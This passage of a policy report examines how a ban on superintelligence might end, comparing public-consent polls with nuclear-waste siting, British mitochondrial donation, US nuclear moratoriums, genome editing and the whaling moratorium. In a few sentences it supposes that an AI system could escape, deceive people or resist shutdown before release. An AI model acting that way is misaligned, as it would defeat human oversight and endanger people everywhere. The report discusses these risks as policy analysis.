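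Polls without an advocacy sponsor point in the same direction, though less strongly. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews in September, found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Neither result establishes how the public would vote on superintelligence, which almost no respondents have used or seen.

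In a 2025 YouGov survey in Britain for the campaign group that drafted the British bill, 73% favoured halting the rapid development of superintelligence (ControlAI, *2025 Poll Results*, 2025). Support for banning smarter-than-human AI was lower, at 60%, and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release (BGR, *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*).

News reports can exaggerate these majorities. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the six-country poll, reported that most adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause. Support was highest in Britain, at 50.8%, which is within the margin of error of an even split.

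A law that ended a ban when "a majority in a national poll" approved would therefore give great power to whoever wrote the question. Legislators could reduce that power by fixing the wording and the alternatives in advance. The question would also need to describe a particular project, its estimated risk and its expected benefits, which no question in these polls did.

### Whose consent counts

The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 people in a country with about 4% of the world's population. In Hardin's press release, the institute's Anthony Aguirre said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable, but "we did". The six countries in the Politico poll have about 8% of the world's population. A failed attempt to build superintelligence could kill people everywhere, and most people live in countries that neither poll covered.

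One answer is a global majority vote in which every person counts equally. China and India have about 35% of the world's people, so if three-quarters of them approved, support of 37% elsewhere would be enough. A proposal could pass even if every American voted against it. No institution can hold such a vote, and some governments would not allow a free one. The closest experiment was the 2021 Global Assembly, an advisory body of 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change.

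Requiring a majority in each state would prevent large countries from outvoting small ones, but it would also let any state block the decision. A few thousand voters in Nauru could keep the ban in force for everybody. The United Nations has 193 members. If each had a 99% chance of approving, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all would approve would be 14%. At 95% each, it would be about 1 in 20,000. Switzerland compromises by requiring constitutional amendments to win a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. A similar rule for the world would require most people and most states to approve, without giving any single state a veto.

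Governments could also consent for their people, as they do when they ratify treaties. This is the only one of the three rules that existing institutions could apply, but governments and their publics can disagree. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, while 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even among his 2024 voters, 44% favoured a pause and 40% continuing, Irtafax reported.

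MIRI's draft treaty would at first narrow consent further, to the American and Chinese governments, whose countries have about a fifth of the world's population. Other countries that signed might share the danger but get little of the profit. They could reasonably ask for a seat on the treaty's Executive Council or a guaranteed part of the benefits in return for their consent.

The American public is divided on whether to give other countries even a limited role. Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act alone. BGR objected to the British proposal because a British ban would not stop other countries from building superintelligence. For the same reason, refusing to lift a ban would not protect Britain if other countries went ahead.

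### How communities consent to nuclear waste

Nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and governments that want to bury it have to find a community that will accept it. Several countries have made consent a legal procedure, with rules on who votes and how late a community can withdraw.

| Country | Who gives consent | When | Last point for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (England's 2018 policy) | Residents of the potential host community | After site investigations, before the developer applies for permission to build | The test of public support |
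| Sweden | The municipal council | Before the national government grants a permit | The council's vote |
| Finland (under the 1987 Nuclear Energy Act) | The municipal council | Before the government's decision in principle | The council's vote |

In England, local councils join a partnership with the developer and can withdraw the community from the process at any time before the test of public support. They also choose when to hold the test and whether to use a local referendum, a formal consultation or a representative poll. National policy does not set a winning percentage. If residents refuse, the search there ends, and if they agree, the developer can apply for permission to build and the councils can no longer withdraw. Lincolnshire County Council withdrew in 2025, long before any test.

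Sweden's procedure for siting nuclear waste depends on elected councillors. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, rejected further investigation in referendums in the 1990s, and the waste company looked elsewhere. Östhammar, which already had a nuclear plant, planned a referendum for March 2018 but cancelled it after a court asked for more evidence on whether the copper waste canisters would corrode. The council approved the site by 38 votes to 7 in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022. The government can override a municipality's veto in exceptional cases.

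Finnish law required the local council's consent before a repository for spent nuclear fuel could be built at Eurajoki. It also required the nuclear safety authority to give a preliminary opinion on the site, and Parliament to ratify the government's decision. Eurajoki's council voted in favour by 20 to 7 in January 2000, and Parliament ratified the decision by 159 to 3 in May 2001. An unfavourable finding from the safety authority or a refusal from the council would have stopped the project. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has a similar structure, but it doesn't name the bodies that would decide.

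The model works for a waste site because its neighbours would bear most of the risk. Even then, the result can depend on where the boundary is drawn. In January 2013, two borough councils in Cumbria, in north-west England, voted to continue looking for a site, but the county council voted against. The search ended because it needed approval at both levels. A poll had found more people across the county in favour than against. Superintelligence has no such natural boundary, because everyone would bear the risk.

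Its timetable is easier to apply to superintelligence. Communities can withdraw while the developer is still investigating, but not once construction has official approval. The equivalent would be a right to withdraw until the final training run begins. A right to withdraw until public release might be useless if the system could escape or resist shutdown before then. Under a staged programme, a government could also seek fresh consent before each training run much larger than the last, since the public would know more each time.

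The British government also pays participating communities up to £1 million a year, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling starts. Supporters see this as fair compensation for a national service, while opponents see it as a bribe. AI companies could make a similar offer on a far larger scale, for example by promising every adult a share of their profits. People might reasonably accept some risk in return, but the poorest would be under the most pressure to agree.

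### Whether the public should have a veto

Critics of public consent doubt that most people know enough to judge. In an American poll, Public First found that 44% of respondents did not know that leading laboratories were trying to create superintelligence, and 23% thought this was a good idea. Beliefs about the danger may also be shallow. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues.

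Opinions that people hold this lightly could change quickly under a well-funded campaign. In a comment collected by thezvi, Kokotajlo recalled hearing at OpenAI that "we need to sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let the company build it. In the industry, AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI with human-level abilities. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. One of thezvi's readers asked whether any technology, from the printing press to the mobile phone, had ever had public support in advance, and suspected that requiring it was an excuse to block AI more or less forever.

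The objection about earlier technologies is weaker than it sounds, because people could mostly refuse to buy a mobile phone and nobody expected phones to kill everyone. Opinion has also been steadier than the critics suggest. In September 2023, 63% of Americans surveyed for the AI Policy Institute wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. Later surveys asked different questions, but there is no sign support for restrictions collapsed as people used AI more.

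It is also unclear whether a better-informed public would consent. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 things that AI might be able to do. Among those with high scores, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But the test included whether AI can already deceive people and avoid being shut down, so anyone who had read about the dangers had an advantage. Other measures of knowledge suggest the opposite. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, as did 46% of those who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert. Some of these respondents do know more, but some also have jobs that depend on AI.

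Defenders of public consent argue that it would be necessary even if the experts were right. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than the patient but still needs permission, because the patient bears the consequences. Vox similarly complains that a handful of chief executives decided for everyone that AGI should exist. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Vox that power is already so concentrated that people don't even have the option of refusing collectively.

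The comparison with surgery is limited because each patient consents individually, while a society decides by majority. If 70% of the world approved, about 2.5 billion people would still face a risk they had refused. Future generations would have no vote. Requiring everyone's permission is unworkable, because one person could then deny everyone else a cure for cancer. A majority vote is better understood as a fair way to settle a disagreement than as permission from each person at risk.

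Much of the public seems willing to leave technical questions to specialists. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked highest, ahead of the companies. That would leave the public to decide whether the benefits justified the risk. A citizens' assembly would suit this task, because its members could hear the scientists' estimate and question them about it. Ireland used one before changing its abortion law. Ninety-nine citizens spent five weekends on the subject and recommended reform in 2017, and a 2018 referendum approved a change to the constitution with 66% of the vote.

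### When scientists and the public disagree

Under the 2025 statement, the ban would stay in force if either group said no. Organisers of a 2015 summit on human genome editing similarly asked for both evidence of safety and "broad societal consensus".

The public might approve while scientists still objected, for instance during a military crisis or after companies had promised generous payments. That consent would be poorly informed if voters believed the system was safe and most specialists did not. The scientific condition would then protect people from a mistake, as the safety authority's opinion did in Finland. But legislators answer to voters, so they could still repeal the ban if most voters supported it.

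If scientists approved and the public refused, the next step should depend on the public's reasons. Some voters might fear an accident that the evidence showed was very unlikely, and a citizens' assembly or a second vote could let them reconsider. Others might accept that the system was safe but object to losing their work or to one company owning it. About 8 in 10 Americans want their government to protect workers from the effects of AI, roughly as many as want it to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. Laws on income and ownership might win over voters who object on these grounds, but more safety research would not.

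Asking the scientists first would prevent some of these conflicts, because voters could then judge a specific project with a published estimate of its risk. The law could require a vote within a year of a favourable finding and, if the public refused, allow another perhaps five years later. It should cancel the public's approval if scientists withdrew their finding before the final training run, since the risk would be larger than the one people had consented to.

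## Earlier bans tied to both safety and public consent

Britain followed a similar order in 2015, when Parliament legalised a fertility treatment called mitochondrial donation after three expert reviews and a public consultation. Restrictions on nuclear power and on editing the genes of future children also combine safety with public consent, but they have had different results. California has waited since 1976, and Oregon since 1980, for a way to dispose of nuclear waste, while other states gave up waiting and repealed similar laws. In 2015, scientists set two conditions for gene editing that closely resemble those for superintelligence, but later groups of scientists kept rewriting the gene-editing conditions.

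### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that release energy from food. They carry a little of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe or fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, an embryologist moves the parents' nuclear DNA, more than 99% of the total, into an egg or embryo from a donor with healthy mitochondria. A girl conceived this way could pass the donor's mitochondria to her children, so many people regard the treatment as a change to the human germline, the DNA that passes from one generation to the next.

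Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as Parliament amended it in 2008, lets clinics place only "permitted" eggs and embryos in a woman. Eggs and embryos with altered DNA do not normally qualify, and anyone who uses one risks up to ten years in prison. But the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), explained in 2013 that the Act lets Parliament make an exception by passing regulations that allow techniques for altering the DNA of an egg or embryo to prevent serious mitochondrial disease.

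The Act does not require anyone to show that the treatment is safe, and it does not mention public opinion. Both Houses could legally have approved the regulations without any evidence as soon as the power came into force. The tests of safety and consent came from the process that ministers and the regulator followed. Strictly speaking, the ban had no exit condition, though Parliament had a convenient way to amend it.

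The process began in February 2011, when the health secretary asked the HFEA for expert views on whether the techniques were safe and effective. A small panel reported that April, and further reviews followed in March 2013 and June 2014. The panel recommended more research each time, and HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2014) collects the recommendations from all three years in an annex. Researchers who wanted the ban lifted therefore had a list of experiments to do, whereas the 2025 statement includes no such list for people who want to build superintelligence.

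The panel never declared the treatment safe. In 2014 it went no further than saying that "the evidence it has seen does not suggest that these techniques are unsafe", and it acknowledged that researchers still had to finish some experiments before clinics could offer treatment. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group, called these conclusions "tepid" in a press release. The release, Bionity's *UK Agency's Update on "Three-Person IVF" Leaves Safety Questions Unresolved*, also argued that a parliamentary vote would be premature. Darnovsky had a point, because finding no evidence of harm means little until researchers have run enough tests. For example, thirty trials without a problem would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

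In 2012 the HFEA tested public opinion on mitochondria replacement through workshops, open meetings, a representative survey, conversations with patients and a questionnaire open to anyone. HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016) lists the project as "Medical frontiers: debating mitochondria replacement". People who chose to answer the open questionnaire were more hostile to the treatment than those in the representative survey. In March 2013 the regulator advised ministers that the public generally supported the treatment, provided that it was safe enough and that clinics offered it under regulation.

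In February 2014 the government opened a consultation on draft regulations that set out exactly what it wanted to allow. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the Department of Health asked for the third safety review as part of that consultation. Neither the government nor the HFEA set a level of public support that the consultations had to show.

The binding test of consent was the vote in Parliament. On 3 February 2015, the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 to 128 in a free vote. Three weeks later, the House of Lords rejected an attempt to delay them by 280 to 48, then approved them. According to the HFEA, the regulations date from 29 October 2015.

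The votes made the treatment legal under licence, but no clinic could start immediately. The regulator first reconvened its expert panel to check whether researchers had done the experiments it had asked for in 2014. Four of the panel's six members had served on an earlier one. In November 2016 the panel recommended "cautious" use in "specific circumstances", according to HFEA's *UK's independent expert panel recommends "cautious adoption" of mitochondrial donation in treatment*. The regulator accepted this advice the following month and licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017.

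The regulator must also approve each patient. To do so, it must find a particular risk that the woman's eggs carry the fault and a significant risk that a person with that fault would develop serious disease. In July 2025, the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies after the treatment. Tests found no disease-causing mitochondrial DNA in the babies, or low levels of it, but doctors will need many more years to learn the long-term effects.

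The votes came four years after the first expert review, and the report of the births was published more than ten years after the votes. Parliament gave its consent before the evidence was complete, instead of waiting for a final scientific finding. Replacing the ban with a licensing system reduced the risk of voting early. If the 2016 panel had found a serious problem, the regulator could have refused every application without asking Parliament to restore the ban.

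### The Warnock inquiry and the superintelligence debate

The licensing system goes back to an inquiry that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired between 1982 and 1984. Her committee recommended a regulator for fertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament adopted both in the 1990 Act.

Members of the House of Lords cited this inquiry on 29 January 2026, when they debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard (2026), Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had asked for the debate, credited the idea to Baroness Harding. She had pointed out that Warnock proposed the 14-day rule when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, so the committee settled the moral question before the technology made it urgent. Hunt added that the resulting framework gave Britain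 a competitive advantage in embryology. Lord Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the same approach eight years earlier, but that nobody had followed it.

Hunt also claimed that Warnock's work on in vitro fertilisation came "long before the scientific developments made it possible". That is true of the 14-day rule but not of the treatment, since the first IVF baby was born in 1978, four years before the inquiry began. Warnock's committee could study a working procedure and a small number of healthy children, whereas an inquiry into superintelligence would have no working system or early results to study.

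The 14-day rule is also a poor model for an exit clause, because it has no exit condition and only Parliament can change it. Warnock is a more useful precedent for choosing who decides. The regulator her committee recommended became a permanent body with the power to inspect and to grant or refuse licences, and ministers could consult it when they considered lifting a different ban decades later. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable, still supported Harding's proposal for a commission on its ethics. A commission could draft the safety test and recommend a certifier even if governments never agreed on a ban.

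### Nuclear plants in California and Oregon

California's law on new nuclear plants is much more explicit than the British Act about how its ban ends. The legislature passed it in 1976, days before voters rejected a stricter ballot measure. The California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019) forbids the state to permit a new plant until the following steps are complete:

1. A federal agency approves a demonstrated technology for the permanent disposal of high-level nuclear waste, the most radioactive kind.
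2. The California Energy Commission finds that this has happened, and reports its finding and reasons to the legislature.
3. The legislature has 100 legislative days to respond. If neither house objects, the commission may start to approve plants.
4. If either house votes against the finding, it must give reasons, and the commission must look at the question again.
5. If the commission reaches the same conclusion, it may approve plants after another 100 legislative days unless both houses pass a statute to overrule it.

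The ban continues by default until the commission makes its finding, and after that it ends unless someone acts to keep it. One house can force the commission to reconsider but cannot block it indefinitely, whereas under MIRI's draft treaty a single government could refuse forever. The law does not require anyone to ask the public directly, so its only test of public consent is the chance for elected representatives to object.

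The condition is also fairly modest. The disposal method must be permanent, but the law expressly does not require a working disposal site when the commission makes its finding. A companion section sets a similar condition for technology to reprocess spent fuel. While the ban lasts, the commission must continue to accept and process applications for new plants. It may do everything except grant the final certificate, so a company that applied early would lose little time once the condition was met.

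Fifty years later, the commission has still not made the finding. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists either, according to *AB 2647* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. The federal government was supposed to begin taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a permanent repository, but the programme ran into technical problems, lawsuits, management failures and rising costs. It lost its funding in 2011 because of Nevada's continued opposition, according to *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a guide from NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association.

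California's condition can remain unmet even if permanent disposal is possible. Finland has built a deep repository at Eurajoki, whose town council approved it in 2000, but California's law counts only a disposal method that the American government has approved. A company could design an excellent reactor for California and still be unable to meet the condition, because approving a disposal method is up to federal officials and depends largely on politics in Nevada.

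The law has this structure partly because California could not judge nuclear safety for itself. Pacific Gas & Electric, which owned the Diablo Canyon plant, argued that federal law already covered the subject. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Tarlock, a law professor, wrote that this surprised many observers because federal law gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exclusive control over nuclear safety. The moratorium survived only because the court accepted that California had acted for economic reasons, since nobody could predict a plant's cost without knowing what would happen to its waste. Many Californians nonetheless regard the moratorium's condition as a safety test.

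Oregon's voters added direct public consent to a similar condition in November 1980, when they approved Measure 7 with 53.2% of the vote (608,412 to 535,049), according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 7, Voter Approval for Nuclear Waste Facilities Initiative (1980)*. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *2017 ORS 469.595* (2017) requires the state's Energy Facility Siting Council to find that an adequate repository for a nuclear plant's waste has a federal licence to operate. This is stricter than California's test, which an approved method could satisfy before anyone built a repository.

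If the council makes that finding and proposes to approve a plant, Oregon's *ORS 469.597* requires a statewide vote at the next general election. Oregonians would be voting on a named plant at a known site, after officials had confirmed where its waste would go. The state has never held such a vote because no repository has the necessary licence, so the consent clause is still untested after almost 46 years.

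Other states combine the two tests in a different order. According to NEI, Maine and Massachusetts ask voters first, and officials or legislators certify the waste arrangements afterwards, so voters would have to decide before knowing whether the waste condition could be met. A company might also spend heavily to win the vote and still be unable to build.

### The states that stopped waiting

Six states have repealed their nuclear restrictions since 2016, by NEI's count: Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana, West Virginia, Illinois and New Jersey. None did so because a permanent repository had opened. Eight states still have restrictions, although not all depend on waste disposal.

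New Jersey replaced its condition for approving nuclear plants with an easier one. In April 2026, the state announced that Governor Mikie Sherrill had signed a law removing the requirement for a federally approved method of waste disposal, which the state described as "an outdated standard that cannot be met". A state official can now approve a plant if it stores its waste safely and complies with federal rules. Kentucky made a similar change in 2017.

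The governor's office defended the change by claiming that these storage methods had a perfect safety record in the United States. Opponents of nuclear power reply that storage was never the question. Haakon Williams, who directs a campaign group, objected in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* that spent fuel stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years and that the country is no closer to a responsible solution. Both claims could be correct, since several decades of safe storage show very little about the next hundred thousand years. New Jersey replaced a condition about the distant future with one about something it could already observe.

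Illinois lifted its ban in stages. An earlier law allowed reactors below 300 megawatts from January 2026, according to IPM Newsroom's *Pritzker signs law lifting moratorium on nuclear reactors*. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed a second law on 8 January that allows reactors of any size from 1 June, according to Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026).

Legislators can remove a requirement for public consent without getting that consent. Montana's voters decided in 1978 that new nuclear plants should need their approval, but the state legislature repealed that requirement in 2021. In Massachusetts, the House voted in 2026 to repeal a 1982 law that requires a statewide vote. Diane Turco, director of the local group Cape Downwinders, called the repeal undemocratic in NEPM's *Repeal of 1982 nuclear law gaining traction on Beacon Hill* (2026). WBUR (2026) reported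 that it was unclear as of late May what the state Senate would do. A 2023 Oregon bill would have shown more respect for the original vote by sending its repeal of the nuclear restrictions to the voters for approval, according to Pischke's *HB 2215 Staff Measure Summary* (2023).

California has kept its condition and ordered a study. AB 2647 began as a repeal bill, but legislators removed the repeal. The final version, which became law on 30 September 2026, requires the Energy Commission to assess nuclear power by January 2028 and recommend changes to state law, including to the moratorium, according to *AB 2647* (2026), a page from the legislative tracking service GovBuddy. Minnesota legislators proposed a similar study, according to FOX 9's *MN lawmakers look to expand nuclear power in push for carbon-free energy*.

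The new California law also clarifies that state agencies may evaluate nuclear energy despite the ban. The moratorium never prohibited this, but the bill's author complained that agencies had cited it as a reason to leave nuclear power out of their 2021 plans for clean electricity. A ban can therefore discourage research that it does not forbid, so the drafters of a superintelligence ban could state from the start that public bodies may study how the ban might end.

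The states had economic reasons to reconsider. NEI lists rising demand for electricity, partly from artificial intelligence, as the first reason. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Rochelle Becker, who opposes nuclear power, also attributed the renewed interest to people who need electricity for data centres. The waste condition lasted for decades while few companies wanted to build reactors, then came under pressure when demand returned.

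It is hard to know how many plants the bans prevented. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate the original agreement to close Diablo Canyon, told Insurance Journal that no California utility or independent power producer had "the slightest interest" in building more, given the cost. If he is right, the moratorium made little practical difference for much of its life, which may help explain why it lasted. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would face strong commercial pressure from the start.

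### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, and the resulting child can pass the change on. The editing tool CRISPR, which biologists developed in 2012, made this far easier. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not develop into babies.

That December, the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society helped convene a summit in Washington. Its organisers said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use "unless and until" researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". They also wanted the question revisited regularly, but did not set a date.

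These conditions are close to those in the 2025 statement on superintelligence and leave most of the same gaps. The organisers did not say who would certify that the conditions had been met, or whether "societal" referred to one country or the whole world. However, their second condition was more precise in one respect, because it required consensus on a proposed application, whereas under the superintelligence statement the public would have to accept or reject the whole technology. A society could accept gene editing to prevent a fatal childhood disease and reject it for choosing a child's height.

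American scientific advisers dropped the requirement for broad societal consensus after little more than a year. In February 2017, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that clinical trials could be permissible if they met ten criteria. These included the absence of reasonable alternatives, a restriction to serious diseases, credible evidence on risks and benefits, and plans to follow the health of later generations. The public would take part in a continuing reassessment. American clinics still could not begin trials, because a rider that Congress renews each year stops the medicines regulator from considering them.

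In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Neither of the 2015 conditions had been met, but a summit statement could not stop him. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The organisers of a second summit, which opened in Hong Kong the week of his announcement, condemned his work as irresponsible. Although it had just made the risks obvious, they also suggested that it was time to define a rigorous path towards clinical trials.

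Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a different design in the journal *Nature* in March 2019. They included Paul Berg, who had led the call for a halt to recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. They wanted a global moratorium with two stages. For a fixed period of perhaps five years, no country would allow any clinical use. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first did three things:

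- announced its plans and discussed them internationally for a set time, perhaps two years
- determined through an open evaluation that the use was justified
- determined that its own society broadly agreed to go ahead

This proposal filled two of the gaps from 2015 by defining consensus as agreement within one country and letting that country's authorities judge whether it existed. This meant a single country could go ahead even if most of the world objected. Governments never adopted the moratorium, so its five-year period did not begin.

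In September 2020, an international commission convened by the American academies and the Royal Society made the safety condition more specific. It said that nobody should try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without causing unwanted ones, which they could not yet do. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases with a single genetic cause, and to couples with little or no chance of having a healthy, genetically related child by other means. The commission also proposed an international scientific panel to assess the evidence. On consent, it asked for "extensive societal dialogue" before a country made its decision, a condition that a government can meet even if people don't end up agreeing.

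The organisers of a third summit, in London in March 2023, were less encouraging and called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", because it had not met the necessary standards of safety and efficacy and because governments had not put rules and ethical principles in place. They noted that public debate was continuing but did not say what result it would need to reach. In May 2025, three organisations that represent scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, twice as long as the one proposed in 2019.

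The restraint has mostly held despite these revisions. The three children from He's experiments are the only confirmed cases of people born from edited embryos. National laws are much of the reason. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice and none expressly permitted it. The summit statements influenced what respectable scientists would attempt, but the penalties came from legislatures and courts.

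### Why only one of these bans ended as planned

| | British mitochondrial donation | California nuclear law | Oregon nuclear law | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test | None in the Act; four expert reviews in practice | A federally approved, demonstrated means of waste disposal | An adequate repository with a federal licence to operate | Safety and efficacy issues resolved; more specific from 2017 |
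| Certifier | The HFEA, with advice from its panel | Energy Commission, after federal approval | Energy Facility Siting Council, after a federal licence | None in 2015; national authorities in the 2019 proposal |
| Test of consent | Consultations, then votes in both Houses | The legislature's right to object | Statewide vote on each plant | Broad societal consensus, then participation or dialogue |
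| Result | Legal under licence | Ban still in force | Ban still in force | Conditions rewritten; no approved use |
| Time taken | Four years from first review to votes | 50 years so far | Almost 46 years so far | Almost 11 years so far |

In Britain, researchers knew which body they had to satisfy, while those who wanted to edit embryos needed a consensus that nobody had the authority to declare. But naming a certifier is clearly not enough to end a ban, since California and Oregon each have a certifier and their bans have outlasted several generations of legislators.

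Those certifiers have been unable to act because they depend on a federal decision. Britain's applicants could meet the safety test themselves by doing the experiments the panel had listed. The genome editing conditions fall between the two. Laboratories can make editing more accurate, but they cannot produce a societal consensus, and any organised attempt to do so would look like lobbying.

British politicians also faced an unusually narrow question. The Act limited the exception to preventing serious mitochondrial disease, and the regulations described two techniques. Members of Parliament could support the regulations and still oppose every other genetic change to embryos. The 2015 summit covered everything from fatal diseases to cosmetic preferences, and people who would accept editing to prevent a fatal disease might refuse if they expected it to lead to cosmetic uses. Later reports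 on genome editing moved towards the British approach by limiting the first uses to a few couples.

Because the question was narrow, voters could decide on a specific text, and nobody had to establish what the public thought about genetic modification in general or interpret a collection of polls. Oregon's law would also put a specific proposal to voters if a plant ever reached that stage. Genome editing has never had an equivalent vote because no government has drafted a proposal and asked for approval.

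Britain may also have succeeded because its statute required so little. If the Act had required "broad scientific consensus" that the treatment was safe, opponents could have gone to court in 2015 and quoted the panel's own list of unfinished experiments. If it had required "strong public buy-in", they could have cited the hostile answers to the open questionnaire, or the quarter of voting MPs who said no. Since the Act contained neither phrase, Parliament could decide for itself how much evidence of safety and public support was enough, which helped patients but would have given a careless government the same freedom.

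Four legal regimes are too few to show which of these features mattered most. Britain also had a regulator with two decades of experience, sympathetic families who wanted healthy children, and no large industry with a lot of money at stake. A country without these advantages might copy the procedure and get a worse result.

### Where superintelligence differs

Warnock's 14-day rule let embryologists test mitochondrial donation on human embryos. They could carry out the whole procedure, examine the embryos for several days and then stop, without any risk to a future child. Superintelligence researchers have no known equivalent, because they could not be sure of containing the system while they tested it.

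Approving cases one at a time also limits the damage from a mistake only if the cases are separate. If the first treatment in Newcastle had gone badly, one family would have suffered, and the regulator could have refused the next application. The first licence for a superintelligent system could put everyone at risk at once. A regulator could still license smaller steps, such as a larger training run or a wider set of tests, but it would learn less about the final step from each one than Newcastle's doctors learned about their treatment from each birth.

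Limits on purpose are also harder to enforce for AI. A clinic can use an egg with donated mitochondria only to help someone try to have a child. A general-purpose AI system that a company builds to design medicines might also be able to write malicious software, and the company could change its use without building anything new. Legislators could vote on a specific project, as British MPs did, but they would need continuing control over who ran the system and how it was used.

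Britain could also decide alone. In April 2016, before any British clinic had a licence, a woman gave birth to a boy after a New York doctor carried out a form of mitochondrial donation, partly in Mexico to avoid American restrictions. Whatever the risk to the child, neither that procedure nor Parliament's decision endangered people abroad. The 2019 proposal on genome editing let countries decide separately for much the same reason. By contrast, a national decision to allow superintelligence would put people in every other country at risk, including those whose governments had voted to keep the ban.

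Superintelligence falls between the British case and the American ones in who controls the evidence. Developers could produce much of the evidence that a control method works, but the 2025 statement also requires confidence that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which depends on rival companies, foreign governments and inspectors. A laboratory with an excellent method might do everything it could and still face a ban because of decisions made elsewhere, as a reactor company in California does.

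Pressure to replace the condition would then grow. New Jersey replaced its requirement for permanent disposal with one for safe storage, which the industry already met. A government eager for superintelligence could similarly accept several years of safe operation by existing models instead of evidence about the new system. The substitution would sound reasonable because the safety record would be real, but that record would not cover dangers that appear only in more capable systems. Drafters could make this substitution harder by listing in the law the kinds of evidence that do not count.

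A ban on superintelligence could also borrow Parliament's two-stage method. A regulator would first publish a list of the experiments it wanted and report on the results. The legislature could then approve regulations for one named project with a stated purpose, while the general ban stayed in place. Each stage would still need its own licence. This would give researchers a target and voters a concrete proposal. It would work only if the regulator could refuse the last licence even after a government and its companies had spent years, and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, preparing for it.

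## Scheduled reviews and the votes needed to end a ban

Most of the proposed bans could be lifted only by a vote of a legislature or a council of governments, even after a clear finding that superintelligence was safe. The voting rule determines how many members it takes to keep the ban in force, whatever the evidence. Two international bans have depended on such rules for decades. In 1982, governments agreed to stop commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990, but the ban is still in force 36 years after that date. Governments can call a review conference on the Antarctic mining ban from 2048, which many people wrongly think is the year it expires.

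### The whaling moratorium

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the 20th century (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018*, 2018). The International Whaling Commission (IWC) regulates whaling under the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946), which gives each member government one vote. A simple majority of those voting can pass a resolution, but changes to the Schedule, an annex of binding rules that includes the catch limits, need three-quarters of those voting. These changes must also be based on scientific findings and take account of the interests of the whaling industry and its customers.

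In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop commercial whaling, according to a hearing of the U.S. Congress (1982). Abstentions don't count, so supporters needed 24 of the 32 votes and got one more than that. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set the catch limits for all stocks at zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission promised to keep this rule "under review, based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest to make a "comprehensive assessment" of its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

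This was a scheduled review without an exit condition. The text did not specify what the assessment had to find, and it did not oblige any government to vote for whaling if the whales recovered. According to a United Nations account, governments made the decision partly because the science was too uncertain for them to agree on catch limits, and partly because they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better science could help only with the disagreement over catch limits.

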